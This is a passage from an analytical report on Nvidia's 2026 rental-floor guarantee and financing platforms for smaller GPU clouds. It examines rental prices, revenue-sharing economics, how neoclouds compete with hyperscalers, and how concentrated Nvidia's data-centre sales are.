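| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.36 | Crosley |
| October 2025 | One-year rental | $1.70 | Nvidia |
| October 2025 | On-demand median | $2.00 | Nvidia |
| March 2026 | One-year rental | $2.35 | Nvidia |
| June 2026 | On-demand median | $2.70 | Nvidia |
| October 2026 | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
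| October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

These measures differ too much to give an exact rate of increase, but none of them suggests that H100s became cheaper during 2026.

Prices for newer chips rose faster and are harder to measure. Tunguz (2026), using an index from the GPU marketplace Ornn, found that the price of a B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median posted on-demand price of $5.45 for the newest group of GPUs in November, up from $2.12 in October 2024. Much of that rise must come from a change in which GPUs were on offer, because the group includes the B200, the B300 and the RTX 5090, which clouds were hardly renting out in October 2024, if at all. The price for the group that contains the H100 and the older A100 rose much less, from $1.35 to $1.60.

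EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave the highest figures, with "implied" prices of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 in late November. Sharon AI's customer agreed in August to pay $4.16 for B300s under a five-year contract. A longer contract should be cheaper, but probably not by that much, so the implied prices are a poor guide to what a startup would pay.

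The July offer can't have caused much of this, since none of the known Nvidia-backed GPUs were running. At most, a few startups may have put off renting because they expected to find GPUs in Melbourne or Batam in 2027. They are unlikely to get a discount there. When an analyst asked Manning whether talks about the guaranteed cluster were at prices similar to the August contract, he pointed to that contract's record price as typical of his discussions with customers, and said Sharon AI was able to raise prices further because of the shortage.

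### Do the revenue share and the floor raise rents?

In the short run, a cloud that has to give Nvidia 40 per cent of the rent above the floor has little reason to pass the cost on to startups, because it would already be charging as much as customers will pay.

As before, let p be the rent, f the floor price and s Nvidia's share. If the cloud owns N GPUs, finds customers for n of them and rents the others to Nvidia, its hourly income is:

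f × N + (1 − s) × (p − f) × n

A higher rent brings in more per GPU but loses customers, so n falls as p rises. The cloud earns the most by setting the rent that maximizes (p − f) × n. That rent is the same whether Nvidia takes 40 per cent, 50 per cent or nothing. This assumes that Nvidia calculates its share for each GPU separately, and that a GPU costs the same to run whoever uses it.

When there are selling costs, revenue sharing slightly raises the lowest rent worth accepting. If those costs are 20 cents per GPU-hour and the floor is $3.68, the lowest rent worth accepting is $3.88 with no revenue share, $4.01 with a 40 per cent share and $4.08 with a 50 per cent share. Startups would notice the difference only when rents were already close to the floor.

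Nvidia's own incentives matter more. If 40,000 GPUs were fully rented and Nvidia took a 40 per cent share, each extra dollar of hourly rent per GPU would bring it about $140 million a year. Manning told investors that this gives Nvidia a reason to help Sharon AI find customers who will pay more. Nvidia can't set the market price this way, but it can steer the GPUs towards the highest bidders. Those are unlikely to be the companies that The Next Web described as otherwise unable to afford them.

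More supply should push rents down, as it apparently did in 2024 and 2025, when Crosley counted more than 300 new providers. The two known deals are probably too small to do this alone. They total 432 megawatts, less than the single 460-megawatt data centre Nscale plans for Anthropic. Much more capacity is coming without any known guarantee. In Australia, eight data-centre operators have committed land and power for up to 2 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's 2-Gigawatt Australia Buildout Shows Sovereign AI Demand Is Real* (2026). Sharon AI's guaranteed cluster is less than 4 per cent as large, so if rents in the region fall in 2027, the July offer will explain only a small part of the drop.

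The floor discourages clouds from cutting prices if demand collapses. A cloud without a guarantee gains from almost any rent that covers its electricity, so it would cut prices sharply to keep its GPUs busy. A cloud with a $3.68 floor would turn down a startup that offered $3.00 and rent to Nvidia instead. If Nvidia used those GPUs for its own research, startups would have fewer cheap GPUs to rent, and rival clouds would have less need to cut their prices.

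The price of a one-year GB300 rental, at $6.75, could fall to the floor in the first year, but it would have to drop 45 per cent. By comparison, the Silicon Data index for the H100 fell 23 per cent in the nine months to June 2025. The floor also drops every year, which gives the cloud more room to cut prices as its GPUs age.

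## Does the offer help smaller clouds compete with hyperscalers?

The July offer lets a smaller cloud build before customers sign, as hyperscalers already can. It can also lower the cloud's interest rate in exchange for a share of its rental revenue. It does little to reduce the hyperscalers' lead in software, and it doesn't address the chips they design for themselves.

### What hyperscalers have that neoclouds lack

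| | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds | What the backstop changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of borrowing | About 5 per cent for Meta in mid-2026 | 5.9 per cent with Meta's contract, about 10 per cent or more without one | Lowers the rate for a cloud with weak credit |
| Building before customers sign | Normal | Rare | Makes it possible |
| Operating margin | 35 to 40 per cent | About 20 per cent | Gives Nvidia part of the rent |
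| Software and sales | Broad platforms, large sales teams | Mostly tools for running GPUs | Very little |
| Chips of their own | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | Few or none | Nothing |

Building early pays best when customers are in a hurry, as they were in 2026. SpaceX leased its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*. The site has a little over 300 megawatts, so Anthropic pays almost $50 million a year per megawatt. SpaceX then agreed to rent capacity to Google for three years, but either side can cancel within 90 days. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026), in *Meta Compute*, write that they had never seen a deal so large and so short, and that no neocloud could finance one.

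A cloud with Nvidia's guarantee could offer something similar on a smaller scale. If Sharon AI rented out its 40,000 guaranteed GPUs at $4.16 per GPU-hour, the price in its August contract, it would earn about $20 million per megawatt each year. Shorter rentals should bring in more. But the cluster will have only 72 megawatts and won't open until 2027, when customers may be less desperate for GPUs.

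The margins in the table come from Tang, who considers the neoclouds' lower margin a strength because it lets them charge less. If a service costs $80 to provide, a cloud that accepts a 20 per cent margin can sell it for $100, while one that wants 37.5 per cent has to charge $128. These margins are before interest, though, and neoclouds pay far more interest for their size than hyperscalers do.

Nvidia's share would use up most of that 20 per cent on an ordinary long contract. At a fixed rent of $4.00 and the average floor of $2.36 from the earlier example, Nvidia's 40 per cent of the difference comes to about 66 cents, or 16 per cent of the rent. The cloud would have less than 4 per cent left to pay interest, so it needs the higher rents that short contracts bring. This makes it hard to compete with a hyperscaler on price.

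Software matters more to some customers than to others. Many companies keep their data and applications on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, and moving them is slow and expensive. AI labs are less tied to these clouds. According to Tang, some labs came to prefer neoclouds because the hyperscalers' extra layers of software slowed the GPUs. Nvidia also supplies data centre designs and programs for managing a cluster and running models on it. Any competent operator can get these, so they help neoclouds catch up with hyperscalers without giving one neocloud an advantage over another.

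Hyperscalers' own chips are the hardest advantage for smaller clouds to match. TechSpot lists Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA. Tang puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for a supplier that helps a hyperscaler make its own chip. At those margins, a chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $40,000 from Nvidia and about $13,300 from the supplier.

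That comparison overstates the hyperscalers' advantage, because they also pay for the design work and their customers may have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips. But the hyperscalers' newest chips are competitive. SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium 3 had improved about as much as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. A cloud in the July programme gets Nvidia's guarantee only on Nvidia hardware, so it pays Nvidia's price for the chips and then a share of the rent it collects.

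### Renting to a hyperscaler

Much of the neoclouds' growth has come from hyperscalers. Meta expanded its agreement with CoreWeave to $21 billion in April 2026 and has signed contracts worth up to $27 billion with Nebius, according to Tom's Hardware. *The AI Infrastructure Stack* puts Microsoft's contract with Nebius at about $19.4 billion. Parameter reported that Microsoft also rents from CoreWeave, which added a contract with another, unnamed hyperscaler in 2025.

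Microsoft and Meta may pay Nebius a total of about $46 billion under their contracts. Nebius's revenue in the three months to September was $981 million, and at that rate it would take almost 12 years to earn that much.

A neocloud with such a contract is a wholesaler. It builds one or two very large clusters to the hyperscaler's requirements, and the hyperscaler brings its own software and engineers. Microsoft can use the GPUs for its own products or rent them to companies that already use its cloud. If it rents them out, Nebius gets more revenue, but those companies remain Microsoft's customers. A neocloud can therefore grow very fast without taking any business from a hyperscaler.

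To compete, a smaller cloud has to persuade a startup or a bank to rent from it instead of from Microsoft. It needs salespeople, customer support and software that a small company can use without a large engineering team, and it has to keep replacing customers that leave. The July offer is meant to finance this kind of business, and Nvidia's reported limits on customers may rule out renting the guaranteed GPUs to a hyperscaler.

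Serving hyperscalers and serving startups also require the same buildings and staff. As long as hyperscalers offer contracts worth $20 billion or more, an established neocloud has little reason to use scarce data-centre space for startups. A newcomer that can't win such contracts has more reason to serve startups, but it has less experience and money.

### Meta's plan to sell computing

On 1 July, the day Nvidia announced its offer, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a business to sell computing capacity it didn't need. Griffin and Wagner describe two options in *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute*. Meta could charge developers to use AI models running in its data centres, as Amazon does with Bedrock, or rent out the GPUs themselves, as CoreWeave does. A week later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed that the company was exploring the idea (Dina,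 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

Investors saw this as worse news for neoclouds than for Amazon or Microsoft. CoreWeave's shares fell 10.8 per cent and Nebius's fell 12.4 per cent, while Meta's rose more than 10 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that CoreWeave and Nebius relied on Meta for growth and that Meta might not need them anymore.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called that reaction a mistake. By their count, Meta contracted more than five gigawatts from clouds and data-centre owners in the first half of 2026, and they expected it to contract more. They thought Meta could more safely order too much capacity because it could sell what it didn't need. They expected it to sell selectively, perhaps in a few very large deals like SpaceX's, and estimated that 200 megawatts could bring in $10 billion a year.

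CoreWeave's results give this view some support. Its backlog of contracted revenue rose from $104 billion at the end of June to $132.5 billion at the end of September, so the news about Meta didn't stop customers from signing. But it's unclear from the total how much of the increase came from Meta, and AI labs could account for most of it.

Meta's plan is a bigger threat to small clouds than to CoreWeave. If Meta ordered too many GPUs, it would already have paid for them, so it could profitably rent them out at any price above their running costs. A small cloud also has to cover its loan payments. Nvidia's guarantee would protect the small cloud's lenders, but the cloud would still lose its startup customers to Meta.

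Meta would need time to reach many of them. eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions* (2026) notes that Meta had the infrastructure but no cloud business that enterprises could buy from. Meta would probably start with the biggest buyers, because selling a few hundred megawatts to Anthropic would take far less preparation than supporting thousands of small customers.

### The difference in spending

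Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel*. CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the largest neoclouds, planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion and about $27 billion respectively for 2026. Together, they would spend around 8 per cent as much as the five bigger companies that year.

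This overstates the gap in the rental market, because hyperscalers use many of their chips themselves. Meta, for example, needs them to choose which advertisements to show. Nebius is also growing quickly. According to Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026), it expects to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, an increase of at least 48 per cent. The hyperscalers' total spending would rise by about 25 per cent if it reached $1 trillion.

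Tang argues that the hyperscalers' financial advantage is shrinking anyway. Google had its first quarter of negative free cash flow, meaning it spent more than its business brought in, and raised $50 billion from shareholders. Microsoft had signed $329 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. Even hyperscalers have limits, but Google could raise $50 billion when it needed to, more than CoreWeave's entire debt at the end of September.

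### The August financing platforms

On 10 August 2026, Nvidia announced a much larger plan to finance its customers' hardware with outside capital. Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR would each set up a financing platform, and together they would aim to raise more than $500 billion over time. According to the joint press release (Apollo, 2026), the companies had signed only memorandums of understanding and still needed to reach final agreements. TechSpot pointed out that nobody had disclosed any committed funding.

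Each firm would make its own assessment of a project's customer, expected GPU use, cash flow and the hardware's future value. Gillespie (2026) reported that the hardware would serve as collateral for new debt. According to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized*, much of the money is likely to come through securitisation, in which a firm bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The investors would include insurers and pension funds, so Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, described the money as coming from people's retirement savings.

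Many reports said Nvidia would support up to 25 per cent of a project. The figure comes from Nvidia's own post on the platforms, not the press release. In the post, Nvidia wrote that it "may" provide residual-value support for up to 25 per cent of "an opportunity" in some cases, after assessing each project. Many projects may therefore get less support or none.

Nvidia didn't explain what the 25 per cent is a percentage of, which could make a large difference to how much it pays. Suppose a platform finances $1 billion of GPUs and expects to resell them for $300 million at the end, but they sell for only $100 million. If Nvidia covers up to 25 per cent of the original cost, its limit is $250 million and it could pay the whole $200 million shortfall. If the limit is 25 per cent of the expected resale value, Nvidia would pay at most $75 million and the investors would lose the other $125 million.

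| | July offer | August platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Lenders and shareholders that the cloud finds | The six firms and their investors |
| What Nvidia supports | Rental income, typically for six years | The hardware's value at the end, in some cases |
| What Nvidia earns | Chip sales and a share of rent above the floor | Chip sales, and possibly income linked to use |
| Who can apply | AI clouds | AI labs, enterprises and AI clouds |
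| Status when announced | Two named clouds had joined | Non-binding agreements |

The entry on what Nvidia earns from the platforms is uncertain because the body of the press release doesn't explain how Nvidia would collect the "long-duration usage-linked revenue" mentioned in the subtitle. That phrase sounds like the July revenue share.

A small cloud without customers would get much less help from the August plan than from the July one. If it can't rent out its GPUs in the first year, support for their resale value several years later won't help it make that year's loan payments. The firms would still want a customer with good credit, or a guarantee like the July backstop. Nvidia hasn't ruled out combining the two, and a cloud that had both would be a safer borrower.

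Nvidia wrote that the platforms are for "qualified" customers but didn't define the word. Because AI labs can apply, small clouds would compete with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic for the financing, and those companies can propose much bigger projects. A lab that financed its own GPUs through a platform might also rent fewer from neoclouds. Larger neoclouds, which have signed contracts and experience building clusters, seem more likely to benefit than a cloud like Sharon AI.

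Investors evidently thought the plan could hurt Nvidia's rivals. Axios reported that shares in Alphabet, Amazon and the chip company Broadcom fell on the news, while Nvidia's were flat. But two of Nvidia's six partners, Apollo and Blackstone, are also funding a competing kind of chip. Apollo had led a $35 billion financing with Blackstone for a Broadcom AI platform in June, according to *Apollo Capital Management, L.P. / Apollo Global Management*. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs, which compete with Nvidia's chips.

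### A rival to the hyperscalers, or clouds that depend on Nvidia?

Tang believes Nvidia is assembling a "synthetic hyperscaler" out of many smaller companies. A hyperscaler raises money cheaply and runs software that lets many customers share its machines. Nvidia now supplies much of the software and arranges some of the finance, while the neoclouds provide the sites and staff. TechSpot found this a persuasive description of what Nvidia has built, but noted that Tang almost certainly has a position in the company.

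The July offer reproduces part of how a hyperscaler works by spreading risk in a way no single small cloud could. Amazon can use income from a busy data centre to cover the cost of an idle one. Similarly, Nvidia can collect a share of the rent from clouds whose GPUs are busy and pay the floor price to those with idle GPUs.

The clouds are still separate companies that compete with one another. If a startup outgrows Sharon AI's cluster in Melbourne and wants to use Firmus's campus in Batam, it would have to negotiate a new contract, transfer its data and perhaps change its software. An Amazon customer could move between two Amazon sites under the same contract. The clouds also can't combine their orders to bargain with Nvidia over the price of GPUs.

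*Neoclouds* (2026), an anonymous wiki page, describes the companies more pessimistically, as a fragile layer that relies on a few customers and on Nvidia. CoreWeave, for example, has several ties to Nvidia, which makes its chips, has promised to rent its unsold capacity and bought another $2 billion of its shares in January 2026. According to Sacra, the two companies also plan to build more than five gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Sacra sees CoreWeave as a friendly channel for Nvidia's chips that competes with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

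This dependence began before 2026. When GPUs were scarce, Nvidia allocated some to the new clouds, which helped create alternative buyers, according to Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026). CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, told Axios he thought Nvidia saw the August platforms as another way to keep customers on its GPUs.

Tang's account and the gloomier one can both be true, because neoclouds as a group can take customers from hyperscalers while each still needs Nvidia. For a small cloud, the risk is that Nvidia's interests change. Nvidia benefits when many clouds compete with Amazon and Google, but it doesn't depend on the survival of any particular one, as Huang's reported remark in Berlin suggested.

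### Neoclouds' results in the second half of 2026

CoreWeave's and Nebius's results show how well neoclouds can compete after several years of growth and with much better access to money than Sharon AI has. They can't show whether the July offer works, because neither company has a known revenue-sharing deal under it.

CoreWeave's revenue rose 168 per cent to $3.66 billion in the three months to September (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). Nebius's revenue rose 68 per cent from the previous quarter to $980.8 million (EconoTimes, *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2*, 2026). Together they took in about $4.6 billion. Griffin and Wagner put the revenue of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses at tens of billions of dollars a quarter, though much of that comes from ordinary computing and storage.

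CoreWeave's operating results improved, but the interest on its debt exceeded its operating profit. It went from an operating loss of $49 million in the second quarter to an operating profit of $207 million in the third. Over the same period, its quarterly interest bill rose from $640 million to $846 million, or 23 per cent of revenue, and it made a net loss of $709 million.

Cheaper borrowing alone would not have made CoreWeave profitable. It had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September. At 5 per cent, about what Meta paid on its five-year bonds, interest for the quarter would have been about $586 million, still almost three times the operating profit. Some of that debt was probably paying for clusters that were not yet earning rent, so the comparison should improve as they open.

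Nebius came closer to breaking even but still made a net loss of $37.5 million. The profits in the headline of Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) are adjusted EBITDA, which nearly doubled in a quarter to $465.8 million. Adjusted EBITDA leaves out interest, tax and depreciation. Depreciation is a major expense for a company that owns GPUs, and Nebius had $260 million of it in the second quarter. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026) reports that the company aims to break even by the end of 2027.

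One likely reason for the difference is that Nebius borrowed less. It emerged from the break-up of the Russian internet company Yandex with cash that paid for many of its early GPUs. Few newcomers have that kind of cash, and a cloud in the July programme would typically borrow most of the cost of its hardware.

Both companies also receive large prepayments from customers. Nebius's customers were due to prepay more than $9 billion in 2026, and CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Intrator told analysts most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 will come from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia. If some of the customers are hyperscalers, they are helping to fund the growth of a company that is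 supposed to compete with them.

Nishball and colleagues hoped that smaller clouds would eventually be able to borrow without a guarantee, but CoreWeave's borrowing plans are discouraging. CoreWeave has a longer record than any cloud known to be in the July programme, yet in November it ruled out selling more unsecured debt through 2027 at current interest rates. It planned a loan tied to customers' contracts instead. The rate discussed in early talks was 7 to 7.5 per cent, about half what investors wanted for lending on CoreWeave's own credit.

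## Does it reduce Nvidia's reliance on a few large buyers?

By late October 2026, Nvidia's sales showed no sign that the July offer had made it less dependent on hyperscalers. The share of its data-centre sales going to other customers had risen sharply, but mostly before July, and it fell slightly in the first full quarter after the announcement. The share also overstates how many independent buyers Nvidia has, because neoclouds rent many of their GPUs to hyperscalers and AI labs.

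### Why a few large buyers are a risk

In the three months to 25 October, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products. If they had put off a quarter of those orders, Nvidia would have lost $15 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue for the period. Its other customers would have had to buy almost a third more to make up for it.

Nvidia would still have to pay for the parts. It orders memory and chip production far in advance, and its purchase commitments had reached $390 billion, according to Tunguz's *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026).

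Large buyers can also bargain, especially if they can switch to their own chips. A 5 per cent discount for hyperscalers would cost Nvidia about $3 billion a quarter. There was little sign of such discounts in 2026. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Kress said that price increases would take effect early in the next fiscal year and blamed memory costs for an expected dip in profit margins. Hyperscalers have little leverage while GPUs are scarce, but would have more if supply caught up with demand.

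Dave Novosel, an analyst at Gimme Credit, told Fortune (2025) that having so few customers was a significant risk for Nvidia, but that these customers had plenty of cash. That is less reassuring now that Google has had its first quarter of negative free cash flow. Hyperscalers are still much less likely to default than most neoclouds, so Nvidia takes on more credit risk when it replaces hyperscalers with neoclouds.

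### Sales to hyperscalers and to everyone else

Nvidia began publishing the split between the two groups in May 2026, six weeks before the offer. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress defined hyperscale customers as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. Neoclouds belong to the other group, "AI Clouds, Industrial, and Enterprise", along with manufacturers, banks and national AI projects.

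Gizmodo described the change as an attempt to prove to investors that Nvidia's revenue was diversified. Huang said the business had grown so large that dividing it up would help people understand it. The figures go back to early 2024, so they show what was happening before July.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other customers | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 51.6% |
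| October 2024 | $15.6 billion | $15.1 billion | 49.2% |
| April 2025 | $22.3 billion | $16.9 billion | 43.1% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31.4% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 32.3% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 42.8% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45.3% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44.1% |

The last row comes from Tunguz, who took it from Nvidia's November commentary. The other rows come from a table Nvidia published in August. The growth rates in the commentary match the August table, so the rows are comparable.

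The share of sales going to customers other than hyperscalers fell during 2025 because hyperscalers spent much more, while sales to everyone else stayed at roughly $16 billion to $17 billion a quarter. The share recovered in early 2026, as sales to other customers rose by 60 per cent between January and April and sales to hyperscalers rose by 2 per cent. It gained almost 14 percentage points between its low in October 2025 and July 2026, with more than 11 of those points coming before the end of April.

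Whether Nvidia has become less reliant on hyperscalers depends on the starting date. Tunguz notes that sales to other customers nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 71 per cent. But other customers' share was at its lowest in the table at the start of that year, and Nvidia relied on hyperscalers more in October 2026 than in the spring of 2024.

In August, Kress expected other customers to drive most of the next quarter's growth, with hyperscaler growth picking up again later. Instead, hyperscalers drove most of it, buying $11.4 billion more than in the previous quarter, while all other customers bought $7.2 billion more.

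One possible reason is Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems. Hyperscalers got it running in about a month, half the time its predecessor took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Vera Rubin shipments came to about $20 billion, close to Kress's forecast of a fifth of data-centre revenue. Hyperscalers may therefore have received a larger share of them than she expected.

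### One company changed groups

When Nvidia first published the split in May, customers outside the hyperscale group accounted for 49.7 per cent of data-centre sales in the quarter to April. In August, Nvidia revised that figure to 42.8 per cent. It had moved one company into the hyperscale group because that company's business model had changed, and restated the earlier quarters to match.

That company's purchases account for the difference between the two tables. It bought about $0.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025, $4.8 billion in the next quarter, $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026 and $5.2 billion in the quarter to April. In the January quarter, it accounted for 29 per cent of the sales Nvidia had originally attributed to the group of other customers.

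Nvidia hasn't named the company. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thinks it is SpaceX, which he estimates made up about 5 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, up from 3 per cent in the previous one (Benzinga, 2026). The tables imply about 6 per cent for the earlier quarter, so at least part of his account is wrong. SpaceX is still a good guess because it had turned its Colossus data centre into a rental business by June, according to The Next Web (2026), which would count as a change of business model.

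The reclassification may also explain why analysts misjudged the July quarter. S&P Global (2026) reported that hyperscale sales beat analysts' forecasts by 11.7 per cent and sales to other customers missed by 4.1 per cent. If the company bought $4.8 billion of products that quarter, as Munster's estimate implies, counting it among other customers again would put hyperscale sales within 1 per cent of the forecast. Sales to other customers would then have beaten their forecast by about 7 per cent and made up just over half of data-centre sales.

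The October dip in other customers' share is small by comparison. They would have needed to buy only about $2.3 billion more to keep their share at 45.3 per cent. A single large cluster arriving a few weeks late could account for that, so a change of one percentage point in one quarter is weak evidence about Nvidia's dependence on hyperscalers.

### Server makers among the largest customers

Nvidia's filings also list, without naming them, customers that account for at least a tenth of its revenue. In the first nine months of the fiscal year that began in late January 2026, four direct customers each accounted for 11 to 13 per cent of revenue, and together for about half. These four are not necessarily Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

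Some or all of these buyers may be manufacturers. A direct customer is any company that buys from Nvidia itself. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its annual report, includes server makers and distributors among direct customers, as well as clouds and AI labs. Indirect customers, including neoclouds, get their GPUs through a direct customer. Clouds and AI labs can be either direct or indirect customers.

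If Microsoft, Meta and CoreWeave all ordered their servers from the same manufacturer, the filing would show one very large direct customer. If Microsoft split its order among four manufacturers, it might not appear in the list at all, even though its spending would determine how many GPUs those manufacturers bought.

This makes changes in the list hard to interpret. In the fiscal year to January 2026, a single direct customer accounted for 22 per cent of revenue. The fall to 13 per cent or less could mean that Nvidia's sales became less concentrated, or only that more manufacturers were building servers for the same hyperscalers. Nvidia wrote in the annual report that its revenue is concentrated among a limited number of both direct and indirect customers.

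### GPUs that neoclouds buy and hyperscalers use

On a call in August, Kress said that customers other than hyperscalers would represent "roughly half" of the data-centre business. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, concluded that Nvidia's fortunes no longer depended solely on the budgets of four or five big technology companies. But Kress also said on the call that one reason for the growth in non-hyperscaler business was that hyperscalers were renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement what they built themselves.

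When Nebius buys GPUs to fulfil its contract with Microsoft, Nvidia counts the sale in a different customer group from Microsoft's. If Microsoft cut its spending and stopped signing such contracts, Nvidia would lose sales in both groups.

Nobody has published the fraction of neocloud purchases that serve hyperscalers, but it is probably substantial. CoreWeave and Nebius planned to spend about $65 billion between them in 2026. Huang told investors that a gigawatt of data centre costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia could receive $40 billion. At that ratio, the two companies would spend about $43 billion on Nvidia's products, almost a third of what the whole group bought in the four quarters to October. Both have very large contracts with Meta and also rent to Microsoft.

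If a fifth of the other group's purchases in October were really for hyperscalers, independent customers' share of data-centre sales would be 35 per cent instead of 44 per cent. If two-fifths were, independent customers' share would be 26 per cent.

AI labs are another source of concentration. Kress expected labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of its business in the following year. A quarter would be about $185 billion, based on Nvidia's November forecasts of about $740 billion in revenue for the fiscal year to January 2028. Her figure excludes labs that don't need this support. It also overlaps with both groups of customers, because labs rent from hyperscalers and neoclouds.

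Tunguz argues that neoclouds and AI labs protect Nvidia from the hyperscalers' custom chips because neither group builds competing chips. That is a fair description of neoclouds, but Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing chips. Huang replied that many such chips only run inference for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's work in every cloud and for every stage of AI development. He expected the labs to remain customers for a very long time. They may well remain customers, but they could still use their own chips as leverage in negotiations with Nvidia, as hyperscalers can.

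Some of the other group's customers are clearly independent of both hyperscalers and labs. In the year to July, Nvidia sold $8 billion of equipment to the car industry for use on companies' own premises, and $7 billion to financial services, manufacturing and health care. If all of those sales belong in the other group, they made up about 14 per cent of its purchases. Nvidia's sales for national AI projects, mostly through regional neoclouds, more than tripled in a year, but Kress didn't give an amount.

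### How much could the July offer have changed?

The July offer could hardly have affected the sales in the table. Nvidia announced it less than four weeks before the end of the July quarter, and the two confirmed clouds planned to start running their guaranteed GPUs in 2027. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, which can be months before a cluster opens, so some of these GPUs could appear in the figures for late 2026. Few, if any, are likely to have shipped by 25 October.

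Nvidia's September 2025 deals with CoreWeave and Lambda might have contributed to the recovery, since other buyers' share began to rise soon afterwards. But neoclouds were already growing quickly. Kress expected them to have about 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from 3 gigawatts a year earlier. That total doesn't include the 0.43 gigawatts that Sharon AI's and Firmus's guaranteed sites will add.

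These sites will also bring in little revenue compared with the rest of Nvidia's business. Kress put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell systems such as the GB300 and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. At those rates, Sharon AI's 72 megawatts would bring in about $1.8 billion and Firmus's 360 megawatts between $9 billion and $14.4 billion. Even if Nvidia received the combined upper estimate of about $16 billion in a single year, it would be about 2 per cent of the revenue Nvidia forecasts for the year to January 2028.

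Unannounced deals probably don't do much to change this. By the end of October, Nvidia had $32 billion of direct agreements with neoclouds, according to Tunguz. If all of them supported hardware purchases in the same proportion as Sharon AI's $4.88 billion guarantee, Nvidia would sell about $12 billion of products through them.

Hyperscalers are placing much larger orders. On the August call, Kress announced that Amazon's cloud business would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028. Sharon AI and Firmus plan to install a combined 210,000 over roughly the same period.

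Tunguz warns that Nvidia's tougher financing terms will give bargaining power back to the hyperscalers, and notes that other buyers' share dipped just as Nvidia was signalling them. The dip is poor evidence for this, because clouds would have ordered many of the GPUs delivered between August and October before Nvidia reportedly paused any deals. His argument is more persuasive for 2027 and later, when a cloud that failed to get a guarantee in late 2026 would otherwise have received its GPUs.

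The best argument for the offer is that it makes it easier for neoclouds to rent GPUs to a wider range of customers. With Nvidia's guarantee, a neocloud can get a loan without promising its whole capacity to one customer, often a hyperscaler. A GPU that Sharon AI rents to a startup therefore does more to diversify Nvidia's business than one CoreWeave rents to Meta, although Nvidia counts both sales the same way in its table.

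That benefit isn't certain even at the supported sites. Kress said the guarantee covers "a portion of the facility's capacity", so a cloud could rent the rest to a hyperscaler unless Nvidia's contract forbids it.

### Figures that would show an effect

Buyers other than the hyperscalers could account for a larger share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2027 even without the July offer. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to increase capital spending by about 63 per cent, from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia forecasts that its revenue will grow by about 75 per cent. If hyperscalers' purchases grew in line with their budgets and data-centre sales in line with total revenue, other buyers' share would rise from 44 to about 48 per cent. An increase of that size would therefore be weak evidence that the offer had reduced Nvidia's reliance on large buyers, particularly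 if Nvidia moved another company between the two groups.

Nvidia could settle much of the question by publishing its sales to clouds in the programme, which investors could compare with the change in the other group's purchases. Investors would still have to judge whether the clouds could have bought the GPUs without a guarantee, and whether Nvidia would have sold the same chips to a hyperscaler. Kress expected supply to fall short of demand until at least the end of January 2028, so until then the offer would change Nvidia's mix of buyers more than its total sales.

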